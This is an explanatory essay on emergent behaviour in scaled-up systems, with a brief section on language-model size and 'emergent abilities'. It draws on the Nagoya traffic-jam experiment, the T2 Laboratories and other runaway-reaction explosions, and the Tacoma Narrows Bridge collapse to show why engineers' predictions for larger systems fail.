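# Emergent properties in larger systems: why engineers' predictions about scaled-up systems can fail

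## What it means for a larger system to behave differently

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part has on its own. For example, many cars on one road can produce a traffic jam, but a single car can't. Emergent properties matter in engineering because engineers usually have to predict how a large system will behave before it exists. Often they are planning a scale-up, which means building or running a larger version of something that has worked at a smaller size. Their predictions are good enough most of the time, but sometimes the larger system does something they didn't predict.

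### A traffic jam with no cause on the road

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, produced jams under controlled conditions. They laid out a circular track 314 metres round in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya and ran between 10 and 40 cars of a single model on it at a time. Students drove, aiming for 30 kilometres per hour. The track had no junctions, slopes or narrow points that could slow the cars.

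Traffic ran smoothly with 25 cars, but jams formed with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 kilometres per hour, although every driver in it was heading forwards. Drivers always vary their speed a little. When the gaps are long, these variations die out, but when the gaps are short, each driver has to brake for the one in front and the disturbance grows as it passes back along the line. Adding three cars to the original 25 cut the average spacing from about 12.6 metres to 11.2, which was enough for jams to form. A value at which behaviour changes in kind is called a threshold.

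The number of cars was not the only factor, however. On the first day the researchers ran up to 40 cars, and speeds did not become more uneven as they added cars. They attributed this to extremely cautious driving and used only that day's warm-up sessions in the rest of their analysis. The threshold of 25 to 28 cars therefore depends on how people drive as well as on the length of the track.

Scientists disagree about what a property needs, besides novelty, to count as emergent. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to computer science, requires only novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. Shininess is emergent because a lump of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. Mass and volume are not emergent, because the values for the parts simply add up to the value for the whole. McKenzie doesn't require sudden change, since some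 materials acquire new properties gradually as they cool. He doesn't require unpredictability either, so a property can be emergent even if everyone predicted it.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers sort emergent properties by whether someone who knew everything about the parts could work out what the whole would do. A property is weakly emergent if they could, at least in principle, though often only by simulating the system step by step. It is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it even in principle.

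In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. The rules include nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five living cells, the "glider", shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would keep growing for ever except to run the rules and watch.

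The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic definition of strong emergence in 1925, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. By his definition, the characteristic properties of a strongly emergent whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Whether anything fits this description is disputed. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau found the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and saw no flourishing scientific research that used it.

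Engineers can mostly ignore that dispute, because the Engineering Professors Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* places most emergent behaviour in engineering in the weak category, with traffic flow as an example. Chalmers mentions another, from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating system overloads when about 35 people are using it. The limit is a property of the whole system in use, and someone with enough patience could derive it from the components. Calling the behaviour of a bridge or a network emergent in this sense means that it is hard to derive from the components, not that physics is incomplete.

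How hard it is to predict a larger system's behavior depends partly on the predictor's model of it. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides about failures in complex systems, the computer scientist John Rushby argues that emergence is relative to the models we hold. Traffic jams look emergent if the model only describes cars travelling at their own chosen speeds. If the model also includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake, it produces jams. Rushby then calls the jam "resultant" rather than emergent, meaning that it is a straightforward consequence of the parts.

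Bedau rejects the idea that weak emergence is only a name for ignorance. He argues that even a calculator with unlimited speed and perfect information would have to simulate the Game of Life to derive some of its patterns, because no other derivation exists. Part of this disagreement is over what "emergent" means. By McKenzie's definition, a traffic jam is still emergent after it has been explained, because a single car cannot have one, and the explanation only removes the surprise. But the two arguments also have practical consequences. If Rushby is right, engineers investigating a failure should look for what the designers' model omitted. If Bedau is right, then for some systems, even engineers with a perfect model can learn what will happen only by running it for as many steps as the behaviour takes to appear.

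After an accident, people often confuse the claim that nobody predicted it with the claim that nobody could have. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, in *Emergence*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, distinguish unexpected properties that someone could have predicted, but that the developers did not consider, from properties that nobody can derive from the parts. A thing may also be predictable in theory but not in practice, they write, as the weather is beyond a certain range. They use "strong emergence" for behaviour that is merely unexpected, such as the cascading North American blackout of 2003, which Bedau or Chalmers would presumably class as weak emergence. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised models are outright unpredictable, but an engineering failure can happen simply because the people responsible did not make the right calculation in time.

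### Why knowing the laws is not enough

*More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), makes the best-known argument that such calculations are harder than they look. Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that everything in nature obeys the same simple fundamental laws. But he denied that being able to reduce a system to simple laws means being able to start from those laws and reconstruct the system. He called the belief he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, and held that it breaks down because of scale and complexity.

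One of Anderson's examples follows a series of molecules as they get bigger. Ammonia is shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen can slip through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, and does so about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and Anderson gives its rate as a tenth of ammonia's. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate, although theory implies that it would eventually. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, can't be expected to flip at all. It keeps the left- or right-handed form in which it was made. The same laws apply to every molecule in the series, but a chemist who knew only ammonia would have a poor idea of how sugar behaves.

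Anderson uses superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electric current without resistance, to show how long it can take to reconstruct a system's behavior from fundamental laws. By his count, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did, even though capable people had tried.

This supports only a claim about difficulty. Anderson says that synthesis, or working up from parts to the whole, is "all but impossible", but his cases start from atoms and electrons, and engineers seldom start there. A bridge designer uses the measured strength of steel and never has to derive it from quantum mechanics. Anderson himself thought that each level of complexity has its own laws, and an engineer who knows the laws at the right level can skip those below it. Prediction becomes difficult when a larger system introduces behaviour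 whose laws nobody has worked out yet.

### Three ways to predict a larger system

Engineers have three main ways of predicting what a larger system will do, and they usually combine them.

Engineers can calculate some properties of a system from its parts. Adcock and colleagues write that a car's centre of gravity and top speed follow fairly simply from its components and how they fit together. Its time round a racetrack is harder to predict because it also depends on the driver, the wear on the car and the conditions on the day. Calculating from the parts can fail if engineers miss an interaction. Rushby describes a design in which engineers have verified that components A and B together do one job and that A and C together do another. C then fails in a way that disrupts the interaction between A and B. The first job is not done, even though A and B are working correctly and C still meets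 the requirement that the engineers checked, because nobody examined all three together. Rushby says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

Engineers can predict how a new design will behave by extending the trend of past designs. If each of the last ten bridges was a little longer and lighter than the one before, and all of them stood, the eleventh will probably stand as well. Adcock and colleagues report the view that real understanding of a design's side effects comes from building many systems of the same type and watching them operate, and that for a new type prediction is "virtually impossible". But a record of successes covers only the sizes and conditions that people have tried. To extrapolate beyond them, engineers have to assume that whatever governed the old designs will still govern the new one.

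Engineers can also test a smaller version of a system. The ring in Nagoya was in effect a fairly good small model of a motorway. On Japanese expressways where traffic flows freely at 120 kilometres per hour, jams set in at about 25 cars per kilometre. On the ring, cars moved freely at about 40 kilometres per hour. Tadaki and colleagues reasoned that a driver going three times as fast needs three times the gap, which would put the ring's threshold at about 75 cars per kilometre. They measured between 80 and 90. The small version matched the large one because the researchers knew to adjust for speed. A small test goes wrong when an important quantity changes with size and nobody corrects for it.

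### The square-cube law

Some quantities always change with size. A cube with sides one metre long has a surface area of 6 square metres and a volume of 1 cubic metre. If its sides become ten times as long, its surface area grows 100-fold, to 600 square metres, and its volume grows 1,000-fold, to 1,000 cubic metres. The surface area per cubic metre therefore falls from 6 square metres to 0.6. Under the square-cube law, which holds for any shape, multiplying every length by *k* multiplies the area by *k*² and the volume by *k*³.

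Enlarging an object without changing its shape changes every property that depends on the ratio of area to volume. Weight is proportional to volume, while the strength of a column or a bone is proportional to its cross-sectional area. A person enlarged ten times in every direction would weigh 1,000 times as much but have bones only 100 times as strong. Each square centimetre of bone would then carry ten times the load, which is roughly the point at which a human thigh bone breaks. Similarly, a liquid that generates heat does so throughout its volume but loses it through the surface of its container, so a large vessel is much harder to cool than a small one of the same shape.

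Engineers can also underestimate how well a larger system will work. In the eighteenth century James Watt had to repair a scale model of a Newcomen steam engine, a type that worked commercially at full size. The model's cylinder had so much surface area relative to its volume that it lost too much heat, so anyone who judged the design by the model would have judged it too harshly.

A larger system can behave differently without any new property emerging. In such cases, anyone who knows the relevant law can calculate the difference in advance.

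### What "larger" means for a language model

A language model is a program that estimates what piece of text comes next after a given stretch of text, so its physical size doesn't matter. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have many billions of them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Training loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Loss and benchmark scores therefore measure different things. McKenzie notes that the "size" of such a system can mean its number of parameters, the amount of data in its training or its run time, so anyone who says a model has grown needs to specify which. Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in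 smaller models and present in larger ones. This definition compares models with each other, not a whole with its parts.

### Four questions about a failed prediction

Reactors, bridges, networks and language models have little in common physically, but the same four questions apply to a failed prediction about any of them: what grew, what people predicted and on what basis, why the prediction failed, and whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would.

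In the Nagoya ring experiment, the number of cars grew while the length of the track stayed fixed. Since the 1990s, theorists had predicted from mathematical models of traffic that smooth flow becomes unstable above a certain density. On the first day, careful driving kept speeds steady even with enough cars on the track that jams should have formed. On the second day, the results matched the prediction.

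The last question is usually the hardest to answer fairly. Once investigators have explained a failure, the explanation tends to look obvious, and it proves that the behaviour was derivable in principle. But whether the designers could have derived it depends on the measurements, theory and computing power they had at the time, and on whether they had any reason to look.

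## A chemical reactor: T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made MCMT, an additive that raises the octane rating of petrol. On 19 December 2007 its reactor burst and the contents exploded, killing four employees and injuring 32 other people. The fullest account is *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It estimates that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT. T2 had already run 174 batches in the same reactor, after about 110 test batches in a laboratory.

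### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

A chemist and a chemical engineer owned T2. Both had worked in the chemical industry, but neither had worked with reactive processes. Between 2000 and 2001, the chemist developed a three-step recipe from old patents and ran the test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the highest yield. The reactor occasionally needed heating but never cooling.

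The accident happened in the first step of the recipe. Operators loaded the reactor with a hydrocarbon called MCPD, a solvent called diglyme and blocks of sodium metal, then heated the mixture until the sodium melted and reacted with the MCPD. This reaction releases heat, so once it was under way, the operators could turn off the heating and the mixture would keep getting hotter.

T2 ran the first batch in its 2,450-gallon full-scale reactor in January 2004, with no cooling planned for the first step. The mixture released unexpected heat, so T2 added cooling to the procedure. Batch 5 ran out of control in the same step, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected, though less severely. T2 changed the recipe with each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. At Batch 42, in July 2005,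 T2 increased the batch size by a third. The Board found no record of a new analysis for the change.

By 2007 the procedure was to turn off the heating at about 300°F (149°C) and start the cooling at about 360°F (182°C). The control system injected water into a jacket around the lower part of the reactor, where it boiled and carried heat away as steam. During Batch 175 the temperature kept rising past the point where cooling should have begun. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst. The investigators couldn't establish which component had failed, but they concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. One stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the water, and the operator had no backup supply readily available.

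### Why a large reactor is harder to cool

A reactor's temperature depends on the balance between the heat the reaction releases and the heat that escapes. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that cooling may become inadequate when a process moves from the laboratory to production. This follows from the square-cube law, because as a reactor gets larger, the volume that releases heat grows faster than the wall area that removes it.

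T2's scale-up was very large. A volume of 2,450 gallons is about 9,270 litres, or 9,270 times the volume of the laboratory reactor. If both vessels have the same shape and are equally full, the calculation is:

- Every length increases by the cube root of 9,270, which is about 21.
- The wall area increases by 21², or about 441 times.
- The wall area per litre therefore falls to 441 ÷ 9,270, or about one twenty-first of its original value.

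At the same temperatures, and with the same flow of heat through each square centimetre of wall, a litre of mixture loses heat 21 times more slowly in the large vessel than in the small one. The true figure for T2 was probably different, because the laboratory reactor was glass and the plant reactor was thick steel with a water jacket. But slower heat loss explains why a reaction that sometimes needed heating in the laboratory needed cooling in the plant.

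### The point of no return

Large reactors are hard to cool partly because, as the mixture gets hotter, heat release rises exponentially while heat removal rises only linearly. If the mixture is twice as far above the temperature of the coolant, the walls remove twice as much heat. The reaction speeds up exponentially because a larger share of the molecules have enough energy to react. As a rule of thumb, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C, and the rate of heat release doubles with it.

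The theory is much older than T2. The Soviet chemist Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, traced it to Jacobus van 't Hoff, who argued in the 1880s that a mixture ignites at the temperature where the heat it releases equals the heat it loses. Semenov put the theory into mathematical form in 1927–28, before reading van 't Hoff. He had been studying how electrical insulators fail. Current heats an insulator, the heat makes it conduct better, and more current flows until the material melts. Engineers call this positive feedback, because the effects of a disturbance enlarge it.

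A simple example with invented numbers shows how the feedback creates a point of no return. Suppose a mixture releases 5 units of heat per minute at the coolant's temperature, and this rate doubles with every 10°C rise. Suppose also that the walls remove 1 unit per minute for every degree by which the mixture is hotter than the coolant.

| Degrees above coolant (°C) | Heat released | Heat removed | Result |
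|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Mixture warms |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Stable balance |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | Mixture cools back towards 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Unstable balance |
| 25 | 28 | 25 | Mixture warms |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | Mixture warms quickly |

Left alone, the mixture settles at 10 degrees above the coolant. If something heats it to 15 degrees above, the walls remove more heat than the reaction releases, and the mixture cools down again. At more than 20 degrees above the coolant, the reaction releases more heat than the walls remove, and each further degree widens the gap. This is thermal runaway, and it continues until the ingredients run out, the vessel bursts or somebody intervenes. Slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* show the same two balance points where a curve of heat release crosses a straight line of heat removal.

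Now suppose the engineers build a vessel of the same shape that holds a quarter more. The wall area per litre falls by about 7 per cent, which is enough to remove both balance points. The reaction now releases more heat than the walls remove at every temperature. The original vessel would have run steadily, but this one is above a threshold size, so the same reaction runs away unless the engineers improve the cooling.

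Semenov noted that researchers often treated the ignition temperature as a constant of the substance, although it depends on the conditions in which the substance releases its heat. The point of no return is likewise an emergent property of the mixture, the vessel and the cooling system together, so engineers cannot find it by studying the chemicals alone.

### Two separate errors

T2's first error was to plan the full-scale process without cooling in the first step, because the laboratory reactor had needed none. Batch 1, almost four years before the explosion, showed that the large reactor did need cooling. T2 corrected the procedure but didn't work out what would happen if the cooling failed, although the large reactor, unlike the small one, depended on a supply of water to remove its excess heat. The reactor's emergency vent had a rupture disk, a plate designed to burst at a set pressure,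 and employees said that the engineer had sized it for the hydrogen gas produced in normal operation. The Board found no evidence that T2 had considered a runaway reaction.

The other error was about temperature. Above 390°F (199°C), sodium also reacts with the diglyme solvent, much more violently than in the intended reaction. The chemist reported that his tests had never gone above 380°F (193°C), so he never saw this second reaction. The plant normally ran the first step at about 350°F, which left a margin of 40°F (22°C). By the rule of thumb, the intended reaction would release heat more than four times as fast at 390°F as at 350°F.

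The Board commissioned tests of T2's recipe in a cell that held 116 millilitres, about a ninth the volume of T2's laboratory reactor. The apparatus limited heat loss through the walls so that a small sample would behave more like the contents of a large vessel. In sealed cells, the intended reaction began at about 350°F and the solvent reaction followed above 390°F. The temperature then rose at up to 2,340°F per minute and the pressure at 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute, and the cells burst. A cell containing sodium and diglyme but no MCPD also burst, which pointed to the solvent as the cause.

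The solvent reaction itself therefore didn't depend on the vessel's size. A test smaller than any of T2's own reproduced it once the testers let the mixture get hot enough. But size determined whether the mixture could reach that temperature by itself. It probably couldn't in a one-litre vessel that sometimes needed heating. In the full-scale reactor, the intended reaction could heat the mixture past 390°F within minutes of a cooling failure.

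Knowing about the solvent reaction would have changed the design. T2's rupture disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board calculated that a relief device set at that pressure, whatever its size, would probably not have saved the reactor once the solvent reaction had started. The same four-inch disk set to burst at 75 pounds would probably have opened during the intended reaction. The MCPD and solvent would then have boiled off, removing heat and fuel for the reaction.

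### Ignorance or emergence?

One could object that this accident has little to do with emergence, and that T2's owners didn't know enough about the process they were running. Earlier published guidance supports this objection. A Health and Safety Executive web page dates the leaflet on thermal runaway to 1997, four years before T2 began building its plant. The agency's 2014 review updated the leaflet's references but left the advice unchanged, so the warning about scale was presumably there from the start. In 2000, the agency also published a longer guide that covered accidents in full-scale processes that had seemed uneventful in the laboratory.

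One of T2's design consultants identified the need for a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a process systematically and asks what could go wrong at each point. The investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did the study. The Board thought that a thorough study would probably have shown that T2 needed to test the reaction's heat output and the limits of its cooling and pressure relief. A 1960 patent also suggested that sodium and diglyme, the solvent, react at a temperature slightly above T2's normal operating temperature.

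The Board found no published information about the specific reactivity hazards of making MCMT, and patents generally don't describe hazards. Chemical engineers often learned little about the subject at university. A 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments found that only 11 per cent required students to study process safety. These facts help to explain why nobody at T2 looked for the danger, even though suitable test equipment was on the market and the theory of thermal runaway was about 80 years old.

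The objection is therefore right that the explosion was predictable. The runaway was still weakly emergent, because it came from the interaction of the mixture, the vessel and the cooling. It surprised T2 because the owners did not account for that interaction. The solvent reaction is a poorer example of emergence through size, since sodium and diglyme react at that temperature in any quantity.

T2 also had evidence from batches 1, 5 and 10 at its own plant that the large reactor did not behave like the small one. Robert Hall, who supervised the investigation, said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009) that the company had failed to recognise the hazard despite several near misses. The many batches that followed may have been reassuring, but they showed only that the process was safe while the cooling worked.

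### Similar accidents

The closest parallel to T2's scale-up is an accident at MFG Chemical in Georgia in 2004, which the Board summarised in its T2 report. MFG tested three batches of a new product in an intermediate 30-gallon reactor, but these tests gave little protection because the company then used a different recipe for its first batch in a 4,000-gallon reactor. For vessels of the same shape, the larger one has about a fifth as much wall area per gallon. The reaction ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. MFG had designed its laboratory tests to maximise yield and reduce costs, and they did not reveal a second heat-producing reaction.

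Synthron, a maker of paint additives in North Carolina, had a runaway reaction in 2006 after enlarging a batch in its usual reactor. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), a customer ordered 12 per cent more than a standard batch would produce, and the plant superintendent decided to make it all at once in the 1,500-gallon vessel. He put almost all of the extra monomer, the ingredient that reacts to form the polymer, into the initial charge. The plant was also short of one solvent, so he and the manager partly replaced it with another, which raised the mixture's boiling point. The initial charge now contained 45 per cent more monomer than usual, at a higher concentration. The extra monomer, higher concentration and higher boiling point each sped up the release of heat, and together they raised the maximum heat output to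 at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe.

This was more than the reactor's condenser could remove. Solvent vapour escaped and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14. A previous manager had set batch sizes by trial and error, increasing them until the condenser was close to its limit. Trial and error can find a workable batch size for one recipe, but it can't show how much heat a different recipe will release. Deposits built up over 30 years had also probably reduced the condenser's capacity by at least a quarter. Synthron had never measured the heat output of its reactions, although its parent company had the equipment to do so in Europe.

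The pattern recurred in November 2024 at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, owned by the Swiss company Givaudan. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) found that a vent valve had failed in the closed position on a 2,500-gallon reactor. Normally water vapour escaped through the vent and carried heat away. With the vent shut, the mixture grew hotter and its sugar decomposed faster and faster, producing carbon dioxide. The reactor was rated for 75 pounds per square inch, and the last recorded pressure was 237. The explosion killed two people.

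In 2012, 12 years before the explosion, Givaudan's subsidiary came close to discovering this hazard when it heated the ingredients of one product in a closed container and saw the temperature and pressure rise sharply. It enlarged the emergency vents on the two reactors that made that product, but assumed no other recipe would behave the same way and didn't test any. When it added two more reactors in 2021, it copied the smaller vent design from an older reactor. After the explosion, the Board tested the recipe involved and the sugar by itself, and both produced dangerous temperatures and pressures in a sealed container.

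Givaudan's hazard, unlike T2's, lay within the normal temperature range. In the Board's main test, the dangerous reaction began at 243°F, well below the operating temperature of 300°F. Givaudan also wasn't scaling up a new process. Its reactor had made the same product at least four times in the previous month without trouble, but the vent had been working each time. The company had never tested this recipe in a closed vessel.

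## Two bridges: Tacoma Narrows, 1940, and the London Millennium Bridge, 2000

A bridge's movement can produce more movement, much as heat produces more heat in a runaway reaction. This kind of feedback destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. In June 2000, similar feedback made London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, sway so much on its opening day that engineers had to modify it. The energy came from the wind at Tacoma and from pedestrians in London.

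### Damping and negative damping

A bridge vibrates when something disturbs it, and the vibration normally dies away because friction in the joints and materials turns its energy into heat. Engineers call this loss of energy damping. They usually model it as a force that opposes the motion and is proportional to its speed:

force = −*c* × velocity

The number *c* is the damping coefficient. Wind or people pushing against a bridge's motion add to the damping. If they push in the direction of the motion, they add energy to the vibration, so engineers count the push as negative damping. The total damping is the bridge's own damping plus these positive and negative contributions.

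In the simplest model, the size of the swing after *t* seconds is proportional to e^(−*ct*/2*M*), where *c* is now the total damping and *M* is the moving mass. Each swing differs from the last by a fixed percentage, shrinking if *c* is positive and growing if *c* is negative. A vibration that gains 5 per cent per cycle doubles in about 14 cycles and is more than 100 times its original size after 100 cycles. When *c* is negative, even a tiny disturbance grows in this way until something breaks or the large movements change the forces.

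### How suspension bridges became so slender

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables slung between towers, and trusses or girders along the deck's edges stiffen it. The truss on New York's Williamsburg Bridge, which opened in 1903, was 40 feet deep, or one-fortieth of the span. The Manhattan Bridge (1909) had a 25-foot truss, and the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge (1939) had solid girders only 11 feet deep. The George Washington Bridge (1931) opened with almost no stiffening.

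Engineers justified these changes with the deflection theory, whose history is described in Griggs's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed the theory, which treats the cables and the deck as carrying loads together. The heavier a bridge is compared with its traffic, the less the traffic bends it, so a long, heavy span needs less stiffening than earlier engineers had thought. The theory works for static loads, which stay constant or change slowly, and engineers still use it.

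The first design for Tacoma Narrows was conventional. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, proposed a 2,600-foot main span with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. By his account, the federal agency paying for much of the project would approve only $7 million and suggested that the state consult Leon Moisseiff. Moisseiff had translated Melan's work and advised on the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges.

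Moisseiff's design had these dimensions:

- The main span was 2,800 feet (853 metres).
- The cables were 39 feet (12 metres) apart, which is 1/72 of the span.
- The girders were 8 feet (2.4 metres) deep, which is 1/350 of the span.

For many years, according to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, engineers had followed a rule of thumb that the depth of a bridge's stiffening should be at least 1/150 of its span. The state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* notes that the bridge's width was also unprecedented for its span. Two existing bridges had longer spans, but they were much wider and heavier. Engineers had therefore tried spans of this length before, but not with these proportions.

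Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They admitted that its narrowness was unprecedented but thought it "should give no concern". They hadn't had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and they trusted Moisseiff's reputation. They based their judgment on how far a steady wind would push the deck sideways, which the deflection theory could predict, and thought the span could have been considerably longer without harm. Another reviewer, T. L. Condron, recommended that the state consider a wider deck, but the state kept Moisseiff's dimensions.

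The reviewers' argument left out forces that depend on the deck's own movement. The historian David Billington, quoted by WSDOT, says suspension bridge engineers of the 1930s barely recognised that wind could move a deck up and down. A federal board of Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, the second part of Griggs's article in STRUCTURE, reprints the board's conclusions. The board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. But tests of rigidity against static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones, and the bridge was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge.

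### From bouncing to twisting

The deck moved up and down in the wind while contractors were still building it. Moisseiff assured them that this was not a problem. He later told the bridge authority that two of his other bridges moved similarly, though less. Motorists called the bridge "Galloping Gertie", and some drove across it for the thrill. Eldridge told a newspaper that the movement did not affect the bridge's safety.

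That was a reasonable view of the bouncing. Engineers had already established that the vertical motion limited itself, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. The federal board found no evidence that the bouncing had damaged the structure. But four months of harmless bouncing, like T2's successful batches, showed only that the bridge could survive the kind of movement it had already made.

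On the morning of 7 November, the wind reached 42 miles per hour, and the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Shortly after 10 am, a band that held the deck's central ties to the north cable slipped. The deck began to twist instead, at 12 cycles a minute, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water. The board thought the slipping band had probably started the twisting.

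Engineers call this kind of motion torsional flutter. The wind separated from the deck at the edge of the solid girder and formed vortices, or swirls of air, which pushed the deck round. As the deck twisted, it altered the airflow and so changed the timing and strength of the next push. Above a certain wind speed, these pushes mostly acted in the direction in which the deck was already turning. The course notes describe this with one equation for the angle of the deck, *θ*:

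*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0

Here *θ*′ is the speed of twisting and *θ*″ is its acceleration. The bridge's own damping is *b*, and *ω* sets the frequency. The wind's contribution, *a*, depends on the wind speed. In a light wind, *a* is negative and the wind steadies the deck, but in a stronger wind *a* is positive and cancels part of *b*. At Tacoma, *a* exceeded *b* in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, so the total damping, *b* − *a*, was negative and the twisting grew exponentially.

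### Why it was not simple resonance

Many physics textbooks have instead attributed the collapse to resonance. A structure resonates when an outside force repeats at the structure's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a child on a swing once per cycle. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, in Physics Today, quotes a textbook account in which the wind supplied a fluctuating force of this kind. But the wind that morning was fairly steady and did not gust at anything close to the bridge's natural frequency.

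A steady wind can still produce a regular force, because vortices break away from an obstacle at regular intervals. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan reported in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991 that these vortices would have formed about once a second, whereas the deck twisted only once every five seconds (cited in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, 2022). Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, repeats their conclusion that the twisting was "self-excited", meaning that the interaction between the wind and the moving deck sustained it. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compare this with a flute or clarinet, which turns a steady stream of breath into a vibration.

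Resonance may still explain the earlier bouncing. According to another article in STRUCTURE, the vibrations before the collapse came from vortices that formed at one of the structure's natural frequencies. Experts still disagree about the details of the final twisting. Allan Larsen objected in 2000 that Billah and Scanlan had not shown how the vortices turned the damping from positive to negative. His objection means the negative damping isn't fully explained, but it isn't evidence that simple resonance caused the twisting.

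### Could the designers have known?

Ammann, who had designed large suspension bridges, thought the failure was part of progress. He wrote that every structure entering "new fields of magnitude" raises problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide.

He was partly right about theory. By the mid-1930s, aircraft engineers had a mathematical account of flutter in thin wings, but it does not apply to a blunt bridge deck. According to Scanlan, one engineer misapplied it to Tacoma in the late 1940s. Scanlan and his students began to develop a workable method in the late 1960s, using measurements from models. Moisseiff therefore could not have calculated in 1938 the wind speed at which his deck would begin to flutter.

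But he could have had it tested. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing a 54-foot model of the bridge in a wind tunnel before the collapse. He had recommended rounded attachments to stop the wind from hitting the flat girders, and the authority had just ordered the steel for them. The federal report of March 1941, less than five months after the collapse, included wind tunnel measurements of how the wind changed the damping of a twisting section of deck. Nobody had made these measurements before construction.

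Airflow round a small model differs in some respects from airflow round a full-sized bridge, and wind tunnels generally cannot reproduce the full-sized conditions. Engineers usually assume that the difference matters little for decks with sharp edges. Scanlan considered that assumption mostly unverified, although he knew of no comparable collapse since Tacoma.

Ammann's claim about experience is weaker. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the Wheeling Bridge in West Virginia in 1854. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed this history. He wrote that the bridge's movements seemed new to modern engineers but "had simply been forgotten". Deep trusses had suppressed the problem for decades,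 so later bridges did not remind engineers of it as they made decks shallower. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design told WSDOT they think a bridge built to it would still be standing.

### Do bridge types fail in cycles?

The Tacoma Narrows collapse is one of five that support a theory about how successful designs lead to failures. Paul Sibly's 1977 doctoral thesis dealt with failures that occur when engineers extend existing methods of design or construction to new situations, as the engineer Henry Petroski explains in American Scientist. Sibly and his adviser, A. C. Walker, published the argument the same year. In a new type of bridge, some effect may be too small to matter, so designers leave it out of their calculations. The first bridges succeed, and later designers make them longer or lighter without checking whether the effect is still negligible. Eventually the effect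 becomes large enough to bring a bridge down.

The five collapses, which Discover magazine lists, are surprisingly regular:

| Bridge | Year | Years since the previous collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Dee | 1847 | – |
| Tay | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 33 |
| West Gate | 1970 | 30 |

Thirty years is roughly a professional generation, so the interval would make sense if young engineers inherit a type of design without learning its limits. In *The 30-year failure cycle*, Brady asks whether the pattern is a coincidence.

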